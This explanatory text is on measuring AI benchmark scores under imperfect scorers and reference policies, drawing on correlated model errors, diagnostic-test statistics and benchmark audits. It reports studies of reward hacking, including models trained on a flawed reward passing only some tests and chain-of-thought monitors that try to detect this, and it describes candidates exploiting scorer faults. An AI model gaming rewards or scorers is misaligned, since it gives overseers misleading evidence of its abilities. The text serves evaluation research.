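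The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The same faults appeared across programming languages and agent systems.

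Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, however, thought their specification was clear and that the faults they described came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis.

A majority vote among three of the agents' programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Two reference policies can also be better than one, even if their errors are partly dependent. In the example with 1,000 inputs, if the two policies shared 3.7 times as many false flags as independence predicts (the ratio in the agents' experiment), 68% of flags would be right. The students' ratio was about ten, which gives the 44% in the table. These comparisons are rough because the experiments counted failures shared by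 any two of many programs, while the example has only two policies.

### Language models with similar errors

Using models from different developers as the two reference policies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. On a leaderboard of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched about 13% of the time. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for those factors. An evaluator who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make especially similar mistakes.

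On another leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this also applies to people.

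A human expert and a rule-based program may be a better pair than two language models, because they are less likely to make mistakes for the same reasons. The evaluator should still check how often their false flags overlap.

### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They usually compare it with a reference standard, the best available way to determine who has the disease. Errors in the standard can bias estimates of both the test's accuracy and the number of people who have the disease.

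Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The reference standard correctly identifies 90% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones. It therefore labels 180 patients as ill, 90 of whom are healthy. A new test that is always right would be positive for only half of those 180, so researchers who trusted the standard would conclude that the new test misses half of all cases. A test that copied every mistake in the standard would appear perfect. The same thing happens when an evaluator judges a candidate by its agreement with a reference policy.

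*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a paper on tests for the bacterium campylobacter, lists several remedies. Researchers can correct the results with outside information, combine several reference standards, or use a latent-class model. A latent-class model treats the patient's true condition as unknown and estimates each test's accuracy from the pattern of results. With three tests, the probability that all are positive is

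P(all positive) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

where π is the share of patients who are ill. Seᵢ is test i's sensitivity, the probability of a positive result for an ill patient. Spᵢ is its specificity, the probability of a negative result for a healthy one. There are similar equations for the other combinations of results. Three tests give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns, so the researchers can solve for all of them. Two tests give only three proportions for five unknowns.

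An evaluator could treat comparisons with three reference policies as the three tests, a flag as a positive result, and a misleading input as an ill patient. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* notes that latent-class models also assume that every test corresponds to the same underlying disease state. This assumption fails if one comparison detects incorrect code and another detects poor style.

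Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated what happens when the errors aren't independent. They generated results for four tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes about ill patients. They created 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of settings, then fitted a model that assumed independence. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points.

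The usual statistical checks identified the related pair in only 10% to 12% of the data sets, and wrongly indicated a relationship between the other two tests in about 50% to 65%.

In one setting, the shared mistakes raised the agreement between the first two tests from 82% to 87%. To fit this higher agreement, the model overestimated the accuracy of those tests. Its other estimates were also distorted, and it predicted 79% agreement between the third and fourth tests. Their true agreement was 82%, so the checks flagged that pair instead of the first two. The checks worked better when the two unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones.

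Agreement among three reference policies is weak evidence that all three are accurate, because they may share mistakes. An evaluator should judge how likely this is from how the policies work, since a later statistical check may identify the wrong pair of policies as sharing mistakes.

### Correcting for noisy review

An evaluator who knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can use a simpler correction formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

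Let θ be the true share of good work, a the probability that a reviewer accepts good work, and b the probability that a reviewer accepts bad work. The total acceptance rate p is then

p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

The first term is good work that reviewers accept and the second is bad work that they accept. Collecting the terms with θ gives p − b = (a − b)θ, so

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Suppose again that reviewers accept 34% of the candidate's work and 68% of good reference work, as in the METR example. Simple division gives 50%, but if reviewers also accept 10% of bad work, the estimate is

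θ = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.58 ≈ 41%

| Share of bad work that reviewers accept | Estimated share of good work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 34% | 0% |

In the last row, reviewers accept the candidate's work as often as they accept bad work, so the formula puts the share of good work at zero. An evaluator can estimate b by including known bad work among the items for review.

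The estimate also inherits the uncertainty of all three rates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ ) / (a − b)

where n is the number of candidate items, m₁ the number of known good items and m₀ the number of known bad ones. With 300 candidate items, 47 good ones and 50 bad ones, the standard error is 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 57%, so it includes the 50% from simple division. Reviewing more of the candidate's work would help only a little, because about two-thirds of the variance comes from the small samples of good and bad work.

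The formula can also estimate the number of misleading inputs from the number of flags. In the earlier example, the evaluator flagged 7.25% of the inputs, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%. The estimated share of misleading inputs is (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 3%, or 30 in 1,000, though the formula can't identify which 30 they are.

The correction becomes unreliable when reviewers accept good and bad work at similar rates, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also fails when there are too few known examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often AI models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For a film catalogue with only three confirmed examples of such items, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also can't recover defects from a judge that flags nothing. In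 one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

Even a large sample doesn't help if reviewers make different mistakes about different policies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for several models assumes the rates are the same for each model. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges favoured some models over others, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. The evaluator should therefore measure the error rates on examples similar to the candidate's.

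### Subtracting a control model's apparent hacks

An evaluator can also estimate false alarms by applying the same definition of misbehaviour to a policy that had no reason to misbehave. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (October 2026) did this with language models trained on programming problems with ten tests each. They rewarded a control model for passing all ten tests, and a second model for passing at least one and failing at least one.

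They labelled a program as a hack if it earned more of the flawed reward than of the true one, meaning that it passed some tests but not all. An honest attempt with a bug gets the same label, so the control models also produced apparent hacks. To estimate the share of the second model's hacks that the flawed reward caused, Yan and Hewitt calculated

R = (h₁ − h₀) / h₁

where h₁ is the second model's rate of apparent hacks and h₀ is the control model's.

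| Base model | Control model's rate | Second model's rate | Share attributed to the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 67% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11% | 61% | 82% |
| Nemotron | 15% | 59% | 75% |

On two other tasks, the control models never produced an apparent hack, so there was nothing to subtract.

Yan and Hewitt used R to assess monitors, AI models that try to detect hacks by reading the reasoning another model writes before its answer. They divided the share of apparent hacks that a monitor flagged by R and capped the result at 100%. A monitor that flagged 39% of the apparent hacks by the first model in the table would get a detection rate of about 50%. This overstates the monitor's detection rate if some of its flags fall on programs that would have contained a bug anyway.

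The 78% also depends on what the evaluator wants to count. Subtraction gives the increase in apparent hacks, which is 67 − 15 = 52% of all programs. Suppose instead that the flawed reward caused a hack in a share h of programs, including some that would have had a bug anyway, and that the model made honest mistakes at the control model's rate in the rest. Then

0.67 = h + 0.15 × (1 − h)

so h is about 61% of all programs, or 91% of the apparent hacks. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 15%.

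Both calculations assume that the control model's apparent hacks are ordinary mistakes. If the control model had also learned to exploit the scorer, the subtraction would remove real hacks along with the false alarms.

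## Reviewing flagged inputs and correcting the score

In the example with 1,000 inputs, one reference policy produced 72 flags, and only 24 of them were right. The evaluator therefore has to find out what caused each flag before changing any score.

### Finding the cause of a flag

A flag can have six main causes. Each has a test that helps to identify it and its own repair.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Repair |
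|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run both policies again | One of the gaps disappears | Withdraw the flag, but check the original transcripts for scoring errors |
| Faulty behavioural measure | Have new reviewers judge both results without seeing the scores, the policies' names or the first verdict | They reverse the first verdict | Correct the measure and recalculate the behavioural gap on every input |
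| Unclear task | Show reviewers only the task and ask what would count as a good result | They disagree, or their answers allow both results | Rewrite the task and run every system again, or drop it |
| Reference fault | Regrade the reference policy's result by hand and try another reference policy | Only the reference policy's score was wrong, and the flag disappears with the other one | Replace the reference policy on that input and leave the candidate's score alone |
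| Scorer fault | Change one component of the scorer and rescore the saved results | The wrong score changes, and answers known to be good or bad get the right score | Repair the scorer and rescore every system |
| Exploitation of the scorer | Close the shortcut and run the candidate again | The candidate stops using the shortcut, or its score falls | Repair the scorer, rescore the old results and run every system again |

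It makes sense to test for chance first, because the typical gap may not exist. The next step is to check the behavioural measure and the task, since either can make a correct score look wrong. Examining the scorer's components is worthwhile only after these checks. Wei and colleagues did this kind of examination by replacing NAVSIM's equation solver and changing nothing else.

A scorer fault can give a candidate undeserved credit whether or not the candidate exploits it. A candidate exploits a fault when its behaviour depends on that fault. If a scorer gives credit for long answers, a candidate that always writes at length benefits by accident, while one that pads its answers only where padding earns credit is exploiting the scorer, intentionally or not. Rescoring the old results removes the undeserved credit in both cases, but it can't show how well the exploiting candidate would have done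 if it had attempted the task properly.

Answers known to be correct are especially useful for testing a scorer. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, found many in an archive of bug fixes written by language models. The models often reproduced the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should always pass the tests. On the bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Nafis reran 80 of the copies recorded as failing, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. The recorded failures were therefore mostly scoring errors, and they affected GPT-4 far more than RepairLLaMA.

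### Faults in reference programs

Two audits from November 2026 show how much the cause matters. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that require AI systems to apply written rules to individual cases, such as calculating a tax bill. It didn't compare a candidate with a reference policy, so it tests the review and correction steps but not the flagging rule.

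In the RuleArena Tax benchmark, taxpayers must subtract one line of a form from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that calculated the reference answers left out the step of replacing negative results with zero. In one case, it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer should have owed $703. A model that followed the form was marked wrong. This reference fault became a scorer fault because the benchmark uses the program's output as its answer key. Xiao and Cai corrected only that step, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

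Xiao and Cai also found two faults in the scorer for another set of tax questions, SARA, as released in the legal benchmark LegalBench. The scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference answer was $259,487. It also rejected every answer to questions whose correct answer was zero. Keeping the decimal point raised the number of correct answers by the model Haiku 5.5 from 8 to 87 out of 96, and then fixing the zero rule added four more.

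The models' answers stayed the same throughout:

| Model | Tax, original (of 300) | Tax, corrected | SARA, original (of 96) | SARA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 8 | 88 |

GPT6 Luna ranked first on SARA before the correction and last afterwards. The differences between the models are small, and each model answered each question only once, so the new order isn't a reliable ranking either. Haiku also lost credit for one answer on the tax benchmark after the correction, because its mistakes had happened to cancel out and produce the old, incorrect reference answer.

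Some reference faults have no effect on the score. DeonticBench, another benchmark in the audit, includes a program for each case that computes the answer from the law and the facts. Xiao and Cai checked 618 cases and found discrepancies in 20 of the programs, yet the scorer accepted the output of all 618. In one case, Alice supports her father Bob and should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for him. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but still reached the correct total of $4,000.

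No score needs correcting in Alice's case, but a reviewer who noticed only the double counting and removed it would cut the exemption to $2,000 and make a correct answer wrong. In 13 of the 20 programs, Xiao and Cai found the discrepancy only by comparing the code with the rules or trying modified inputs. An evaluator who reused such a program as a reference policy could get wrong answers on new cases after seeing no sign of a problem in the old ones.

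The audit doesn't show how common these faults are. Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks and many of the cases deliberately, used AI models to help with the review, and had no tax or legal experts check the results. Reviewers checking a suspected fault also knew what it was, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Passing without reaching the target

The second audit concerns CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a description of a known software vulnerability and must write an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed version. But the fixed version may contain several repairs, so an input that triggers a different bug can also pass.

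Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked whether each crash had the same underlying cause as the one in the task's original crash report. They studied one run of the model GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks. The study tests an independent behavioural measure rather than a comparison between two policies, because the crash report isn't a policy.

| Result | Intended bug | Another bug | Not enough evidence | Total |
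|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Failed because both versions crashed | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |
| Failed because the vulnerable version didn't crash, or there was no submission | – | – | – | 72 |

The pass rate was 85.3%. Counting only the passes that triggered the intended bug lowers it to 78.8%.

The 89 passes in the second column probably have different causes. In 110 tasks, both the description and the developers' patch pointed to a different bug from the one in the crash report. Of the 70 passes on these tasks, 28 (40%) triggered another bug. The agent may have followed the description, in which case the task is at fault. Ding and Wu found no inconsistency in 1,169 other tasks, where 39 of 1,052 passes (3.7%) triggered another bug. The scorer seems too permissive in those 39 cases. The agent is unlikely to have exploited the scorer deliberately in either group,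 because it couldn't test its inputs on the fixed version.

Ding and Wu recommend a different repair for each cause. If the description covers more than one bug, the benchmark's developers should narrow it. If the fixed version still contains the intended bug, they should replace it with one that doesn't. If the description and the patch concern the wrong bug, they should identify the right one and rewrite both. If a task's target remains uncertain, they should rebuild or remove the task.

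The 20 failures in the first column are also worth reviewing. These inputs triggered the intended bug, but the fixed version crashed too. Some may be correct submissions that failed because the fix was incomplete, although the study didn't determine the cause. An evaluator who reviewed only passing submissions would miss any correct submissions that were marked as failures, so the review could only lower the score.

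The 78.8% figure is an estimate, not a corrected score. An automatic comparison of crash reports identified 782 of the inputs that triggered the intended bug, and an AI model judged nearly all the remaining cases. Nobody has independently checked these verdicts.

### Why reviewing only the flags is misleading

Medical researchers argued for years about a similar way of reviewing disagreements, called discrepant analysis. A laboratory runs a new test and an established one on every sample, and uses a third test only where the first two disagree (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*).

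Researchers have a sensible reason for using this method. As Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, researchers can use the third test to credit the new test for detecting infections that the established test missed.

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the new test's apparent accuracy but never lower it. Suppose the two tests disagree on 100 of 1,000 samples, so the new test appears to be 90% accurate. If the laboratory settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, about 50 would be decided in the new test's favour, and its apparent accuracy would rise to about 95% without any new evidence. Both tests may be wrong on some of the 900 samples where they agree, but nobody rechecks those samples, so the shared errors don't lower the figure.

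In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, a study of a chlamydia test, the researchers retested only the disputed samples. This raised the new test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%, and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of this improvement may be real, but the procedure would have tended to produce an improvement anyway.

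Some researchers had argued that discrepant analysis usually gave less biased estimates of specificity than growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, disagreed and used a published example to show that the method could substantially overstate both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu's deeper objection was that a new test should never help decide which patients are ill, because researchers judge the test against that decision. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, used an invented example to show how much the method could inflate the results. Hadgu (2000) replied to McAdam in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, agreeing that the method was biased and again calling it unscientific. The FDA, the US medical regulator, also singles out the practice and its problems in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests.

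An evaluator who reviews only flagged inputs has the same problem, because nobody checks the inputs on which the scorer and the behavioural measure share a mistake. After correcting the 24 misleading inputs, the evaluator might conclude that the rest of the benchmark was sound.

### Sampling the unflagged inputs

The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged inputs as well. Suppose the evaluator checks 100 of the 928 unflagged inputs and finds one that is misleading. The estimated total is

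24 + 928 × (1/100) ≈ 33

so the comparison probably found about 24 of 33 misleading inputs, or 72%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single case. An exact 95% confidence interval for one case in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The unflagged inputs could therefore include anywhere from the one known case to about 50, which puts the total between 25 and 74. If the evaluator checked 400 unflagged inputs and found four misleading ones, the estimate would still be 33, but the upper limit would fall from 74 to about 48.

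A problem can exist in a set of inputs even if a sample contains no cases of it. By an approximation called the rule of three, if a sample of n contains no cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate is about 3/n. Ding and Wu used this rule to check their audit of CyberGym's tasks. Two rounds of AI review had both found no inconsistency in 1,134 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed this for all 40 that they sampled. The upper limit is therefore 3/40, or 7.5%, so up to about 85 of the 1,134 tasks could still have had an inconsistency.

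An evaluator can oversample some kinds of input, such as score ties, but then has to weight the results. Ding and Wu's reviewers checked 90 tasks and changed two labels (2.2%). Both came from an oversampled category. Weighting each category by its real size reduced the estimated error rate to 0.85%.

The reviewers shouldn't know which inputs are flagged, since they may look harder for faults in those. Nafis used a similar precaution when two people reviewed 44 groups of uncertain patches. The two reviewers also received 60 patches that other people had already judged, but they weren't told which patches those were or shown the earlier verdicts.

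### Reporting unresolved cases as a range

Some cases will remain unresolved even after careful review. For a single system, the evaluator can calculate the score twice, once counting all unresolved cases as wrong and once counting them all as correct. In the CyberGym run, ten passes lacked enough evidence, so the score could be from 78.8% to 79.4%. The range is much wider for the PatchDiff sample, where reviewers couldn't decide about 51 of 77 patches, so the share of incorrect patches could be from 29% to 95%.

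These two calculations aren't enough to compare systems. Suppose system A has 70 correct answers and 10 unresolved ones on 100 inputs, while system B has 72 correct and 4 unresolved. If all the unresolved answers are wrong, A trails by 2 points. If they are all correct, A leads by 4. But A's could all be wrong and B's all correct, or the reverse, so A could be anywhere from 6 points behind to 8 points ahead.

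Nafis gives a general formula for this range. In the simple case where each system gives one answer per input, it becomes

lowest difference = (c_A − c_B − u_B) / n

highest difference = (c_A − c_B + u_A) / n

Here n is the number of inputs, c_A and c_B are the numbers of answers known to be correct for systems A and B, and u_A and u_B are the numbers of unresolved answers. The unresolved counts leave out any input on which both systems gave the same answer, because that answer is right or wrong for both and can't change the difference between them. Nafis calls a comparison "decided" if the whole range lies on one side of zero, and "open" otherwise.

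Even a few unresolved cases can leave close comparisons undecided. Nafis compared a method for choosing among candidate patches against 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the 55,466 patches had no verdict, but this left four of the 16 comparisons undecided. Counting every unresolved patch as wrong would have given the method three more wins, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, before the evidence supported them. Further evidence later confirmed these wins.

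Tests can show that a patch is wrong but can't prove that it is right, so more testing can only move the range towards the difference that results if every unresolved patch is wrong. If the two systems tie at that point, no number of tests can show which is better. Nafis spent 34.7 hours of computing time on tests that, for this reason, could never have decided one of the comparisons. Rerunning the supposedly failing copies of the developers' fixes took 0.8 hours and decided it.

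It also helps to report how many confirmed verdicts would have to be wrong to reopen a decided comparison. For 12 of Nafis's comparisons the number was at least 29, but for the four that had been open it was between two and nine. The range doesn't account for chance in which inputs the benchmark includes, so it should be reported alongside an ordinary confidence interval.

### Repairing, dropping and rescoring

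If a repair changes only the answer key or the scorer, the evaluator can rescore the saved answers, but if it changes the input, every system has to attempt the corrected version.

Xiao and Cai used a set of bankruptcy problems with partly worked solutions to show that correcting the score requires new answers, because it can't be calculated from the old ones. After they corrected the amounts in those solutions, Haiku's right answers rose from 50 to 68 out of 69, but Gemma's fell from 65 to 64.

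A clarification can also change the task. In RuleArena, systems have to calculate the total cost of a flight with several bags, but the rules don't specify which bags get the free allowance. One choice gives $1,019 and another gives $949. Telling the systems to minimise the cost would resolve the ambiguity, but it would also add a requirement, so the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

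The evaluator should drop an input if nobody can establish the right answer and rewriting it isn't practical. PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether systems can judge if an agent broke a rule, includes 60 groups of test cases in which identical inputs have opposite answers. A system that always gives the same answer to identical inputs must get at least 61 of these cases wrong. The conflicts show that something is wrong with the labels or the inputs, but not which labels are right.

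An evaluator who drops an input for one system should drop it for all of them. The scorer for ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark, ignored any question for which a model's file had no valid answer. Gemma had valid answers to 232 of the 285 questions and scored 58.0%, while Haiku had valid answers to all 285 and scored 58.6%. Counting the missing answers as wrong reduced Gemma's score to 47.2%. The evaluator should also publish the score before and after dropping inputs, with the number of inputs in each case.

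After a repair, the evaluator should rescore every system, including the reference policy, even if only one candidate was under suspicion. If Xiao and Cai had corrected the SARA scores for Haiku alone, Haiku would have led Gemma by 91 to 8 instead of 91 to 88. The repair should also apply to every input that the fault could affect, because the flagged inputs are a biased selection, containing only those on which this candidate differed from this reference policy. The evaluator should then repeat the comparison, since the new scores may create reversals or remove old ones.

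### What to hide from the candidate's developers

The comparison becomes less useful if developers use the flags to improve the candidate. They may fix the underlying problem, but they may also train the candidate to avoid flags on those inputs.

Wu and colleagues show the danger in an experiment on 449 coding tasks. Language models revised their patches using feedback from AI-generated tests, and the researchers then ran tests the models hadn't seen.

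| Model | Passed the visible tests, before and after revision | Also passed the hidden tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 → 251 | 179 → 187 |
| GPT-4o | 176 → 198 | 118 → 127 |

With each model, 22 more patches passed the visible tests after revision, but only eight or nine more also passed the hidden ones. Revision helped, though much less than the visible test results suggested. The experiment covers only two older models and one method of revision, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or methods.

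An evaluator who expects to test later versions of the candidate should therefore keep some material secret:

- a random set of inputs, chosen before the first comparison, with all scores and flags on them
- a second reference policy and its outputs
- the reviewers' instructions and their verdicts on the secret inputs

Even when the inputs are hidden, a developer who can submit many versions and see whether each one passes can select the version that happens to do best on them.

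The secret set must also be large enough to contain some misleading inputs. If 33 in 1,000 inputs are misleading, a random set of 50 has about a 19% chance of containing none, while a set of 200 would contain about seven on average. Once the developers have seen a secret input or used its results, the evaluator needs to replace it with a new secret input, but can keep the old one as an ordinary test.

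Repairs to the scorer also need to be tested on the secret set, with a fresh blind review, to see whether they work on inputs that weren't used to make them. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the scorer until the flags disappear may only have made its scores agree with the reference policy on the flagged inputs.
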